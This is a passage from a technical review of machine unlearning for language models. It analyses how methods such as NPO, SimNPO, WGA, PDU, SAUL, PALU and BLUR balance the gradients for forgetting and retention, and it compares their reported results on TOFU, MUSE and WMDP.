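BLUR produced more forgetting than a plain sum with both NPO and RMU, and with NPO it also preserved more general knowledge. MMLU scores still depended more on the forget loss than on whether BLUR or a plain sum was used. With RMU, the tuned value of $\gamma$ was 0.00125, so the retain gradient had up to 800 times the weight of the forgetting gradient. Forgetting had priority there only in the sense that the projection stopped the large retain term from undoing it.

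The results on MUSE News cast some doubt on the legal argument. BLUR with NPO removed all verbatim memory and lowered knowledge of the forget set to 29.0, close to the retrained model's 33.1, while keeping 46.7 of the original 55.2 on the retain set. But its privacy leakage was 109.5 per cent, about as bad as GradDiff's, so a membership test could still identify the deleted articles. Giving this forget loss priority may therefore not be enough to comply with a privacy law.

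Reisizadeh and colleagues write that putting retention first is not a good choice, either conceptually or numerically. They give no numbers to support this, and the results for PCGrad and SAGO suggest that putting retention first can work well.

### Setting a limit instead of an order

A developer can also avoid ranking the objectives by fixing an acceptable level for one and optimising the other. In *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025), the limit is on retention:

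$$\min_\theta f(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_R(\theta) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = (1+a)\,L_R(\theta_0).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original model and $a$ is the increase in retain loss that the developer will tolerate. Entesari and colleagues point out that the retain loss is already low for the original model, so it need not be lowered further. Minimizing a weighted sum still pushes it down, which can overfit the retain set and interfere with forgetting.

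Their algorithm, primal-dual unlearning (PDU), alternates between two updates:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(\nabla f + \lambda\, g_R), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda\,(L_R - \varepsilon)\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the retain weight. PDU first trains for some epochs with $\lambda$ fixed. After that, $\lambda$ grows while the retain loss is above the limit $\varepsilon$ and shrinks while the loss is below it. For example, if $L_R$ starts at 0.10 and $a = 0.2$, then $\varepsilon = 0.12$. With $\eta_\lambda = 5$, a retain loss of 0.20 adds 0.4 to $\lambda$, and a retain loss of 0.10 subtracts 0.1. If the loss stays low long enough, $\lambda$ reaches zero and the model trains on forgetting alone.

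PDU is therefore another form of GradDiff with a changing weight, but its weight depends on the retain loss rather than on the angle or lengths of the gradients. It can correct damage from any cause, including curvature and Adam, as long as the damage shows up in the retain loss, whereas GRU only prevents damage predicted by the first-order estimate. But PDU reacts after the loss has risen, so a forgetting gradient that grows quickly could do a lot of harm before the multiplier is large enough to counter it.

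*GUARD* (2025) connects the two approaches by deriving the single step that best raises the forget loss while the retain loss rises by no more than a small limit. The solution subtracts part of the retain gradient from the forgetting gradient. In the worked example, with a penalty of $\tfrac12\|\Delta\|^2$ on the step $\Delta$, a limit of 0 gives GRU's direction, a limit of 1 gives the plain sum, and a limit of 3 or more gives pure gradient ascent. Choosing a weight in GradDiff therefore sets a limit on how much the retain loss may rise in one step, but this limit changes as the gradients change. *GUARD*'s own method gives less weight to the forget texts whose gradients are most aligned with the retain gradient, rather than subtracting that gradient.

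The theory behind PDU requires both losses to be convex in the model's outputs. Under that condition, a standard result lets one solve the constrained problem by finding the best multiplier. Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail for a real network, whose outputs are not convex in its parameters. *Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) proves a similar result for image generators without assuming convex constraints, but leaves open whether the algorithm converges. Nobody has yet solved this problem for language models.

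Entesari and colleagues combined PDU with a forget loss that flattens the model's predictions over the vocabulary. On TOFU's 10 per cent split, Llama-3.2-3B had a utility of 0.68 after unlearning, slightly above the original 0.66. Their measure of forgetting, the harmonic mean of three scores, rose from 0.08 to 0.91. The retrained model scored only 0.69, so PDU overshot. The unlearned model's answers were also noticeably less fluent.

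On MUSE News, the limit on the retain loss did not preserve knowledge. Llama-2-7B's score on the retain set fell from 0.56 to 0.40 with PDU but only to 0.48 with GradDiff, though GradDiff also produced somewhat less forgetting. On Llama-2-13B, a larger model than most in these experiments, the retain score was higher with GradDiff (0.49 against 0.45) and forgetting was about equal. Entesari and colleagues note that they could not tune their settings extensively, and they ran GradDiff only with equal weights. The loss on retain texts may also be a poor proxy for the ability to answer questions about them.

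Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, turn the constraint around:

$$\min_\theta L_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_F(\theta) \ge \alpha.$$

The developer sets a threshold that the forget loss must reach, and forgetting beyond it brings no benefit. The run minimises only the retain loss, which is bounded below, unlike the GradDiff objective. The threshold also gives the run a natural stopping point, which neither NGDiff nor AutoLR provides.

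SAUL uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty to the usual multiplier term to make training more stable. The rule for the multiplier is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \mu\,(\alpha - L_F)\big),$$

and apart from the refinements below, the update direction is $g_R - \lambda g_F$. With $\alpha = 3$ and $\mu = 0.5$, a forget loss of 1 raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. If the forget loss then jumps to 4, $\lambda$ falls only to 0.5, so the model goes on forgetting for a while after it has met the target. Once $\lambda$ reaches zero, only the retain loss drives the training, unless the forget loss drops below the threshold again.

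Choi, Yang and Park add two further components. SAUL computes each gradient at slightly altered parameters, chosen to raise the retain loss or lower the forget loss, so that small later changes to the weights are less likely to undo the result. It also keeps separate Adam averages for the two gradients, which rescale each gradient by its own recent size, much as NGDiff does. If the multiplier $\lambda$ scales the gradient before Adam does, Adam will largely cancel that scaling, and $\lambda$ will mainly switch the gradient on or off. On TOFU, adding only the multiplier rule to several existing methods improved their utility after forgetting, which suggests that the threshold helps without the other components.

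The threshold $\alpha$ applies to the average loss, so the constraint can hold while the model still has most of the forget set memorized. If nine forget texts out of ten still have a loss of 0.01 and the tenth has a loss of 30, the average is 3.0 and the constraint holds. The right value of $\alpha$ is also hard to know. The obvious choice is the retrained model's loss on the forget set, but a developer does not have that model and would have to estimate the value, perhaps from similar texts that were not in the training data.

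Another option is to protect only part of the retain set at first. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) separates the retain texts that closely resemble the forget set from the rest. Its first stage raises the forget loss while holding the loss on the less related texts at its original value, again with an augmented Lagrangian. This avoids the worst conflicts during forgetting, but the model is likely to get worse on the related texts. The objective is still the unbounded $-L_F$, so the experimenter has to decide when to end this stage.

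*BLADE* (2026) provides some direct evidence about which objective should come first. Its method combines a multiplier with an inner loop that restores retention before each forgetting step. On MUSE Books, putting forgetting in the inner loop instead made the multiplier grow without limit and reduced the harmonic mean of the scores to 0.506. The paper concludes that restoring retention should come first. Reisizadeh and colleagues recommend the opposite, but BLUR has no multiplier that could diverge, so the result may not apply to it. *BLADE*'s method was also sensitive to other choices. Training all the parameters instead of using LoRA lowered the knowledge score on the retain set from 0.658 to 0.306, and the method worked only with a bounded forget loss whose gradient fades as the model forgets.

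## Forgetting losses whose gradient fades

Most of the remedies so far keep gradient ascent as the forget objective and change how its gradient enters the update. Another view is that ascent is the wrong objective, because its gradient on a text is at least as large after the model has forgotten the text as before. The weights, norms and projections then all have to limit a gradient that is no longer useful. On this view, one should first choose a forget loss whose gradient fades as the model forgets, and then consider the optimiser.

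### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) takes its loss from preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. *Negative Preference Optimization* treats every forget text as a rejected answer and leaves out the preferred one. Let $p_\theta$ be the probability that the current model gives to a whole text, $p_0$ the probability before unlearning, and $r = p_\theta/p_0$. The loss, averaged over the forget set, is

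$$f = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\left(1 + r^\beta\right),$$

where the experimenter chooses $\beta > 0$. It cannot fall below 0, which it approaches as $r$ goes to zero.

Since $p_0$ is a constant, the gradient of $r^\beta$ is $\beta r^\beta\,\nabla\log p_\theta$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla f = \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla \log p_\theta.$$

The factor $\nabla\log p_\theta$ is what gradient ascent would use for this text. NPO is therefore gradient ascent with a weight in front, and the weight depends on how much of the text's original probability is left:

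| Ratio $r$ | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $10^{-1}$ | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 0.89 | 0.18 | $2 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| $10^{-30}$ | 0.67 | 0.002 | $2 \times 10^{-30}$ |

A ratio of $10^{-30}$ is less extreme than it looks, because in a 50-token answer it means each token has kept about a quarter of its original probability.

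For plain gradient steps, the weight acts as a separate step size for each text. Suppose one text in a batch still has $r = 1$ and another has reached $r = 10^{-30}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the first moves the model at the full learning rate and the second at one five-hundredth of it. A smaller forget weight in GradDiff or a lower learning rate would slow both equally. If a text becomes more probable than it was at the start, its weight rises above 1, towards a limit of 2, and the larger steps push its probability back down.

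Stopping gradient ascent early is a cruder way to get the same effect, and it does not work well. In the TOFU experiments of *Negative Preference Optimization*, ascent's forget quality on the smallest split peaked at the sixth gradient step and then collapsed. On the larger splits its best value was below 0.05, so no stopping point would have been good enough. NPO's forget quality levelled off after several epochs and stayed there.

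### How much more slowly NPO diverges

The 2024 paper also proved that, for two-class logistic regression trained with plain gradient descent, the distance from the starting parameters grows linearly with the number of steps under the ascent loss but only logarithmically under NPO. The proof assumes that the forget examples are nearly orthogonal to one another and don't outnumber the input dimensions.

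As a rough calculation, let $s = -\log r$ and suppose that each step at full weight raises $s$ by 1. Ascent reaches $s = 1{,}000$ after 1,000 steps and 10,000 after 10,000. NPO with $\beta = 0.1$ raises $s$ by only $2/(1+e^{0.1s})$ per step, so it reaches about 53 after 1,000 steps and about 76 after 10,000. Because $s$ never stops growing, the parameters can still diverge under a loss with a lower bound, though very slowly.

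The theorem doesn't cover Adam, whose rescaling could undo the fading, though in short runs it mostly doesn't. With the usual settings, Adam's average of squared gradients reaches back about 1,000 steps, and an NPO run on TOFU's 5 per cent split takes about 60. If the gradient has full strength for 10 steps and 0.2 per cent of that for the next 50, the average still includes the large early gradients, so the last step is about 1.3 per cent of the usual size. Over many thousands of steps, the rescaling would gradually undo the fading, unless a retain gradient dominates the update by then.

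### Length and the reference model

The weight depends on the probability of the whole text, so it also depends on the text's length. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to 0.18 when $r = 10^{-10}$. If the drop in probability is spread evenly across tokens, each token of a 20-token answer keeps 32 per cent of its original probability, but each token of a 200-token passage keeps 89 per cent. NPO could therefore nearly stop lowering the passage's probability while the model can still recite it.

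In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) object to the comparison with the original model for other reasons. The comparison requires a text that the model had barely learned to lose as large a share of its probability as one it had memorised. They also point out that most of the weights are close to 1 in the first epoch, so NPO begins much like gradient ascent and can damage the model before the gradient fades. On TOFU's 5 per cent split, NPO's forget quality was 0.58 for the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 for the longer half.

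Their replacement, SimNPO, drops the original model and normalises for length. Let $n$ be the number of tokens and $q = p_\theta^{1/n}$ their geometric mean probability. With SimNPO's optional margin set to zero, as it usually is, the loss and its gradient are

$$f = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+q^\beta\right), \qquad \nabla f = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{2q^\beta}{1+q^\beta}\,\nabla\log p_\theta.$$

The fading now depends on the average token's probability, regardless of length. SimNPO also needs a much larger $\beta$ than NPO, because at $\beta = 0.1$ its fading factor is still 0.77 when the average token's probability has fallen to 0.01.

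With Llama-2-7B on the 5 per cent split, SimNPO raised forget quality from 0.79 to 0.99 and utility from 0.57 to 0.58. On MUSE News, it lowered knowledge of the forget set from 56.9 to 44.8 (33.3 for the retrained model) and privacy leakage from 108.9 to 72.9. It kept slightly more knowledge of the retain set, 39.7 against 37.6, but still far less than the original model's 54.3.

SimNPO only partly fixes the slow start of the fading. A memorised text has $q$ close to 1, so its fading factor also starts near 1, and the early difference between texts comes from the factor $1/n$. Fan and colleagues report that $1/n$ without fading improves on GradDiff. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) argues that without the original model, nothing in the loss limits how far the new model drifts, and finds much lower utility with SimNPO even with a retain term. NPO's comparison with the original model also limits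 drift only weakly, because it covers only the forget texts.

### A weight for every token

A model may have forgotten the name of a university but still know the date of a degree in the same answer. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore weight each token separately. Their weighted gradient ascent (WGA) multiplies each token's ascent gradient by $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that token.

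They trace the trouble with ascent to the factor $1/p$ in $\nabla\log p = \nabla p/p$, which grows as a token becomes improbable. This is only half of the story, because $\nabla p$ shrinks at the same time. In the two-token example from earlier, the two effects cancel and leave a gradient on the logits of length $\sqrt2\,(1-p)$, which levels off. The weight is useful anyway, because it turns a gradient that levels off into one that vanishes:

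| Probability of the token | Ascent | WGA, $\alpha = 1$ | WGA, $\alpha = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.093 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.022 |
| 0.1 | 1.27 | 0.13 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 | 1.40 | 0.014 | almost 0 |

The program has to treat the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. WGA is then ordinary descent on $p^\alpha/\alpha$, which is bounded below by 0. If the program also differentiated the weight, it would minimise $p^\alpha\log p$, which is lowest at $p = e^{-1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 5$, that is $p = 0.82$, so the model would forget almost nothing.

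Wang and colleagues also applied NPO's own weight token by token. On the 5 per cent split with Llama-2-7B, they measured extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model completes exactly when given the rest. The token version did better than ordinary NPO on both sets, raising extraction strength from 0.17 to 0.50 on the retain set and lowering it from 0.08 to 0.02 on the forget set. But the logarithm of forget quality was −10.0 with ordinary NPO and −32.1 with the token version, the same as before unlearning.

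A second comparison has the same split between measures. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, tested several losses on the same model and forget set, each with a retain term:

| Forget loss | Extraction, retain set | Extraction, forget set | Forget quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.63 |
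| Gradient ascent | 0.21 | 0.00 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| SimNPO | 0.68 | 0.20 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.61 |
| WGA | 0.66 | 0.0002 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.62 |
| SatImp | 0.69 | 0.003 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.62 |

SatImp gives each token the weight $p^5(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that token. The factor $1-p$ lowers the weight of tokens that the model predicts almost with certainty. In the paper that introduced SatImp, human annotators marked the tokens in TOFU's answers that carry the facts, and these tended to be the less probable ones.

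WGA and SatImp remove the targeted text almost completely and do little damage elsewhere, but their forget quality shows that they remain far from the retrained model. Yang and colleagues play down forget quality for this reason, and Wang and colleagues state that they aim for full removal. For a developer who wants a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data, the forget-quality results in the table count against both methods.

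### Why a retain term is still necessary

All of these losses shrink the forgetting gradient, but none accounts for its direction relative to the retain gradient. Wang and colleagues computed the inner product between the gradient of each forget objective and the gradient of the loss on the other data. NPO and its token version still had a harmful overall effect on the other data, because the small harm from each step added up over the run. They recommend a retain term in every case, preferably a penalty for changing the original model's predictions on the retain set.

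Fading makes this term much more effective. In the earlier example of GradDiff's brake, the retain gradient balanced the forgetting gradient only after retain tokens had fallen from 0.99 to about 0.70. If the forgetting gradient carries a weight of 0.18, the same calculation gives

$$\sqrt2\,(1-p_R) = 0.18 \times 0.3 \times 1.40,$$

and $p_R \approx 0.95$. But where the balance lies still depends on the weight $\lambda$ on the retain loss, so the experimenter still has a ratio to tune.

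In *Negative Preference Optimization*, the best ratio of retain weight to forget weight varied considerably. On the 10 per cent split, raising the retain weight from 0 to 2 improved both utility and forget quality, but raising it to 5 improved utility further and lowered forget quality. The paper suggests that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO changes the facts in it, which is roughly what a retrained model would produce. With equal weights, NPO's forget quality was only about 0.001 when the forget set was half of TOFU. Successfully forgetting 50 and 90 per cent required retain weights of 5 and 12.

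The retain term may also be too weak at an ordinary weight. On the biology part of WMDP, *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* reports that MMLU accuracy fell from 59.8 per cent before unlearning to 30.8 after NPO alone and 38.2 after NPO with a retain term. Projecting the forgetting gradient brought it to 55.4, so the choice of update still mattered with NPO.

### Forgetting that stops too early

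If the gradient fades too soon, the model keeps knowledge it should have lost. Yang and colleagues ran NPO on WMDP with only the forget set. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64.6 to 52.6 per cent, still far above guessing, and accuracy on the cybersecurity questions rose from 39.2 to 46.2. MMLU accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.5 to 56.1. In the same experiment, WGA reduced biology accuracy to 24.7 per cent but also reduced MMLU accuracy to 29.6, so the model lost most of the general knowledge that MMLU tests along with the hazardous material.

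NPO without a retain term had the opposite problem in the experiments just described. Biology accuracy fell to 27.1 per cent and general ability collapsed, although the starting scores were almost the same in both papers. The fading gradient evidently doesn't determine by itself where forgetting stops, and the choice of $\beta$, learning rate and run length can still lead to either failure.

$\beta$ has no safe default. As it approaches zero, NPO becomes plain gradient ascent, and at $\beta = 1$ the weight falls to 0.18 by the time a whole answer has become ten times less probable. Yang and colleagues varied the corresponding exponent in the token weights and found, as expected, that larger values protect retention but weaken removal. *BalDRO* (2026) objects to the whole family because the weight formula is fixed in advance and cannot account for a text that is unusually hard to forget or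 one whose removal does unusual harm.

### Where the lost probability goes

The newest objections concern the direction of the ascent gradient. An ascent step shifts probability from one token to others, favouring those that are already likely. A step of size $\eta$ taken directly on the logits raises each alternative token's logit by $\eta$ times that token's current probability.

Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.60, a close synonym 0.30, and ten other tokens 0.01 each. After one step with $\eta = 1$, the right token is at 0.44 and the synonym at 0.45. The model now favors the synonym over the exact word, so it still gives the answer. NPO, SimNPO and WGA only multiply this step by a weight, so they move probability to the same tokens more slowly. Zhai and colleagues make this argument against negated cross-entropy in general, and *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* reports "spurious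 unlearning" with both ascent-based and NPO-based methods.

Zhai and colleagues flatten the likely alternatives instead. Their method, PALU, first uses a language model to mark the sensitive words in each answer. At the first few tokens of each marked span, it takes the $K$ tokens that the original model ranked highest and minimises

$$\frac1K\sum_{i \in \text{top } K}(z_i - c)^2,$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $c$ a fixed target. Once the first tokens of a name are uncertain, the model has little chance of producing the rest, so PALU leaves the later ones alone. A separate penalty keeps the predictions for ordinary words close to the original. The gradient fades as each logit approaches $c$, and this loss, unlike NPO's, reaches its minimum at finite logits.

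On TOFU's 5 per cent split, they report these scores:

| Method | Forget quality, Llama-2-7B | Utility, Llama-2-7B | Forget quality, Llama-3.1-8B | Utility, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| SimNPO | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| PDU | 0.002 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| PALU | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

PDU, the constrained method of Entesari and colleagues, flattens the predictions over the whole vocabulary, and on Llama-2-7B it did much worse than flattening only a few tokens. PALU's advantage over NPO in forget quality is less clear. With 200 questions, a forget quality of 0.63 means that the two cumulative distributions of truth ratios differ by at most 7.5 percentage points, and 0.71 means 7.0, a difference of one question. PALU's gain in utility is more convincing, since it recovers most of what NPO lost.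 But PALU also uses information that NPO lacks, because another model identified which words matter. Flattening also has a limit, because with $K = 10$ the right token could keep up to a tenth of the probability.

*Distribution Preference Optimization* starts from the complaint that NPO tells the model what to avoid but never what to prefer. Writing good substitute answers by hand is laborious, so the method (DiPO) builds its preferences from the model's own predictions. At each position it makes one distribution $\pi_w$ in which the model's favourite tokens are weaker, and another, $\pi_l$, in which they are stronger. If $D_w$ and $D_l$ are the total Kullback-Leibler divergences from these two distributions to the current model, and $D_w^0$ and $D_l^0$ the same quantities for the original model, the loss is

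$$f = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[(D_l - D_w) - (D_l^0 - D_w^0)\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Training moves the model towards $\pi_w$ and away from $\pi_l$, and the factor that comes from $\sigma$ fades as the gap widens, much as in NPO.

The paper reports a forget quality of 0.86 for DiPO on TOFU's 10 per cent split, against 0.45 for its strongest competitor. The sample answers show a less clear advantage. When asked what language an invented author writes in, the NPO model still gave the correct answer, English, and it answered another question with a string of repeated words. The DiPO model answered the first question by saying that the author's newest books are in Chinese, "unlike her earlier works written in English". The paper counts this as successful forgetting, although the answer still mentions the correct language.

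## What explains the reported gains: size, direction or tuning

Normalising gradients, projecting gradients and using fading losses have each beaten plain GradDiff in experiments by the researchers who proposed them, but the explanations for the gains differ. Normalising should help if the forgetting gradient is too large, and projecting should help if that gradient points against the retain gradient. The gains could also come from tuning, if researchers tune their own methods carefully but run GradDiff with settings taken from other work.

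### How far the two gradients oppose each other

Projection changes nothing unless the cosine between $\nabla f$ and $g_R$ is negative. Reisizadeh and colleagues plotted this cosine as they used NPO to unlearn MUSE News from Llama-2-7B, and it was mostly negative at retain weights from 0.5 to 2. The pattern was similar in their GradDiff runs. For GradDiff on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* reports an average cosine of −0.40 over 100 steps with Zephyr-7B.

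Zhong, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation*, found cosines of only 0.04 to 0.08 between pairs of objectives when Llama-3.2-3B began to unlearn MUSE Books. The three objectives were to lose the target knowledge while keeping general ability, to keep knowledge of neighbouring topics, and to resist an attack in which the user writes the start of a compliant answer for the model to continue. The first objective already combines forgetting with retention, so none of the pairs compares plain forgetting with plain retention.

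*AIM* (2026) measures the cosine between the forget and retain gradients in each layer of the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both pictures and text. The cosine is negative only in the late layers.

| Data | Model | Gradients compared | Stage | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE News | Llama-2-7B | NPO or ascent, and retain loss | Whole run | Mostly negative |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Zephyr-7B | Ascent and retain loss | Average of 100 steps | −0.40 |
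| MUSE Books | Llama-3.2-3B, last three layers | Pairs of three broader objectives | Early | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| Multimodal benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B, image encoder | Forget and retain, by layer | Before unlearning | Negative in late layers |

The forget loss probably explains much of the difference between the language-model results. For gradient ascent, $\nabla f = -g_F$, so a cosine of −0.40 means that $g_F$ and $g_R$ have a cosine of +0.40. Training on the forget texts would therefore also improve predictions of the retain texts, as expected if both contain ordinary language. Zhong and colleagues instead train the model to imitate a teacher model that is given written instructions about what to withhold. The teacher still writes fluent text, so imitating it need not work against general ability.

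The format of the data also affects how the gradients align. When Zhong and colleagues rewrote all their training texts as questions and answers, the cosines became strongly positive. But different formats do not always make the gradients nearly orthogonal. The gradients still conflicted in the WMDP experiment, where the forget set comes from GitHub and the retain set from Wikipedia.

Noise pulls a measured cosine towards zero, which could matter most early in a run, when the true retain gradient is short. If the noise in a retain batch is three times as long as the true gradient and unrelated to it, a true cosine of −0.40 would appear as $-0.40/\sqrt{1+9} \approx -0.13$. A value of 0.04 is still too large to be chance, since two random vectors with a hundred million entries typically have a cosine of about 0.0001.

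It is also unclear whether lower conflict causes better retention. In the WMDP runs, the average cosine between the forget and retain gradients was −0.52 with PCGrad, −0.40 with GradDiff and −0.35 with SAGO. The SAGO paper suggests that its method moves the model to a region where the objectives conflict less. But PCGrad kept more general ability than GradDiff, even though its gradients conflicted more. The gap between GradDiff and SAGO is small, and the paper gives no measure of its variation.

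### What the angle leaves out

The same cosine can be harmless or very harmful, depending on the lengths of the gradients. With a cosine of −0.40, the plain sum raises the retain loss, to first order, only when the ratio $\rho = \|\nabla f\|/\|g_R\|$ is above 2.5. The next table gives the cosine between each method's update and $g_R$, where a positive value means the retain loss falls. PCGrad here is the version that gives retention priority and projects over the whole model.

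| Cosine of $\nabla f$ and $g_R$ | $\rho$ | Plain sum | NGDiff | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| −0.40 | 10 | −0.31 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 0.06 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.06 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

When the gradients have the same length, normalising changes nothing and projection helps if they conflict. When the forgetting gradient is ten times as long, normalising helps at either angle. Projection also prevents first-order harm in the conflicting case, but most of its step then goes into forgetting. In the two rows with a cosine of 0.06, projection does not change the update. If unlearning gradients were usually that close to orthogonal, projection over the whole model could not explain any large gain.

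The SAGO paper gives some indirect evidence about the relative lengths of the forgetting and retain gradients. GradDiff's combined gradient had an average cosine of 0.50 with the forgetting gradient and 0.42 with the retain gradient. If the forgetting gradient had been far longer, these values would have been close to 1 and −0.40. The two gradients were therefore probably similar in length in most steps, and the average update still pointed towards a lower retain loss. The paper nevertheless concludes that the forgetting signal dominates.

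GradDiff did little damage in that setting, lowering MMLU accuracy from 59.8 to 55.6 per cent. Accuracy was 58.5 per cent with PCGrad and 59.7 with SAGO, and the angle may well account for gains of this size. On the biology questions, GradDiff reduced MMLU accuracy to 25.1 per cent. The cosines and lengths from those runs would be much more useful for explaining why models collapse, but the paper doesn't report them.

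Reisizadeh and colleagues provide another clue about length, although they present it as an argument for giving forgetting priority. They measured how well the plain sum $u = \nabla f + g_R$ serves each objective:

$$A_f = \frac{\nabla f^\top u}{\|\nabla f\|^2} = 1 + \frac{\nabla f^\top g_R}{\|\nabla f\|^2}, \qquad A_r = \frac{g_R^\top u}{\|g_R\|^2} = 1 + \frac{\nabla f^\top g_R}{\|g_R\|^2}.$$

During NPO training, the priority kept switching between the two objectives. When the inner product is negative, the objective with the longer gradient always has the larger value of $A_f$ and $A_r$. The frequent switching therefore means that the gradients' relative lengths kept changing, at least while the gradients conflicted. NGDiff would remove this switching because normalising the gradients makes $A_f$ and $A_r$ equal. The plot therefore supports normalising at least as much as it supports BLUR's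 projection.

*CURE* (Chen, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measure to a Llama-2-7B model that recommends films and also found frequent switching early in unlearning. The paper argues that neither objective should have priority in that application.

### Conflict in individual layers and directions

A single cosine for the whole model can also hide conflict inside it. The inner product is a sum over layers,

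$$\nabla f^\top g_R = \sum_\ell (\nabla f_\ell)^\top g_{R,\ell},$$

so if one layer contributes −3 and another +3, the gradients look orthogonal overall. A projection over the whole model would then do nothing, whereas separate projections would correct the first layer. The result from *AIM* makes this more than a theoretical possibility, although it comes from an image encoder. It also fits the finding, described earlier, that PCGrad works slightly better when it treats each module separately.

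Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, look for conflict at a finer level. They take the combined gradient of one weight matrix, $G_u = G_f + G_r$, and split it by singular value decomposition into directions $v_i$ with strengths $\sigma_i$. Along one direction, let the forgetting part have length $a = \|G_f v_i\|$, the retain part length $b = \|G_r v_i\|$, and the cosine between them be $\cos\psi_i$. Then

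$$\sigma_i^2 = a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\cos\psi_i.$$

If both parts are substantial but their sum is weak, they must largely cancel. For example, with $a = b = 1$ and $\sigma_i = 0.4$, the cosine between them is −0.92. Bai and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind, so they delete the weakest directions, keeping the strongest 70 per cent by default.

This test can detect conflict only where the two parts have similar lengths. With $a = 100$, $b = 1$ and the parts pointing in exactly opposite directions, $\sigma_i$ is 99, so the method keeps a direction in which forgetting far outweighs retention. Normalising the gradients before combining them might make the test more useful.

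The gains on language models were small and uneven. With Llama-2-7B on TOFU, Bai and colleagues added their rule to the best unlearning method they had tested that does not use fixed replacement answers. On the 10 per cent split, utility rose from 0.731 to 0.748 and the forgetting score from 0.951 to 0.956. On the 5 per cent split, the forgetting score rose from 0.926 to 0.941, but utility fell from 0.752 to 0.728.

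However, Choi and colleagues' results suggest that weak directions are not mainly a source of harm. They found that Muon, an optimiser that strengthens weak directions until they match the strong ones, usually did better than AdamW with GradDiff. Perhaps balancing the two objectives helps more than conflicting directions hurt, but neither experiment tests this.

### BLUR's comparison with NGDiff

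The effect of tuning is easier to study when one group has run another group's method. Reisizadeh and colleagues compared BLUR with NGDiff and several other methods on MUSE, using Llama-2-7B. The scores measure knowledge, and every method in this table removed all measured knowledge of the Books forget set.

| Method | Learning rate, News | Forget set, News | Retain set, News | Retain set, Books |
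|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | none | 63.9 | 55.2 | 66.9 |
| GradDiff | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 31.3 | 22.9 | 14.4 |
| NPO | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 43.9 | 37.5 | 31.8 |
| SimNPO | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 46.2 | 35.9 | 49.3 |
| NGDiff | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 35.7 | 41.8 | 44.1 |
| BLUR with NPO | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 29.0 | 46.7 | 52.7 |

BLUR kept the most knowledge on both sets of texts, but its settings were also tuned the most. Reisizadeh and colleagues searched over the forgetting weight $\gamma$, the NPO setting $\beta$ and two learning rates for BLUR, but used settings from earlier papers for GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO. They ran those three methods at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and found that BLUR could not forget the news well enough at that rate while preserving utility. So BLUR's gain of 9.2 points over plain NPO may come from the projection, the higher learning rate or both.

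NGDiff ran at a constant learning rate here, without the automatic rate that raised its utility in Bu and colleagues' experiments. The settings also list $\beta = 0.1$ for NGDiff, although its published formula contains no $\beta$, and the text doesn't explain this. The forget loss in this comparison may therefore have been NPO rather than gradient ascent.

Six of the seven people who proposed NGDiff also co-wrote BLUR. This makes a careless implementation of NGDiff less likely, but it also means the comparison isn't independent.

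The paper that introduced MUSE gives GradDiff a retain score of 27.3 on News, compared with 22.9 here. For SimNPO, Fan and colleagues reported 39.7, compared with 35.9 here. So runs of the same named method by different groups can differ by about four points, and BLUR's 4.9-point lead over NGDiff on News is only slightly larger than that. NGDiff's 18.9-point lead over GradDiff is much harder to dismiss as variation between runs.

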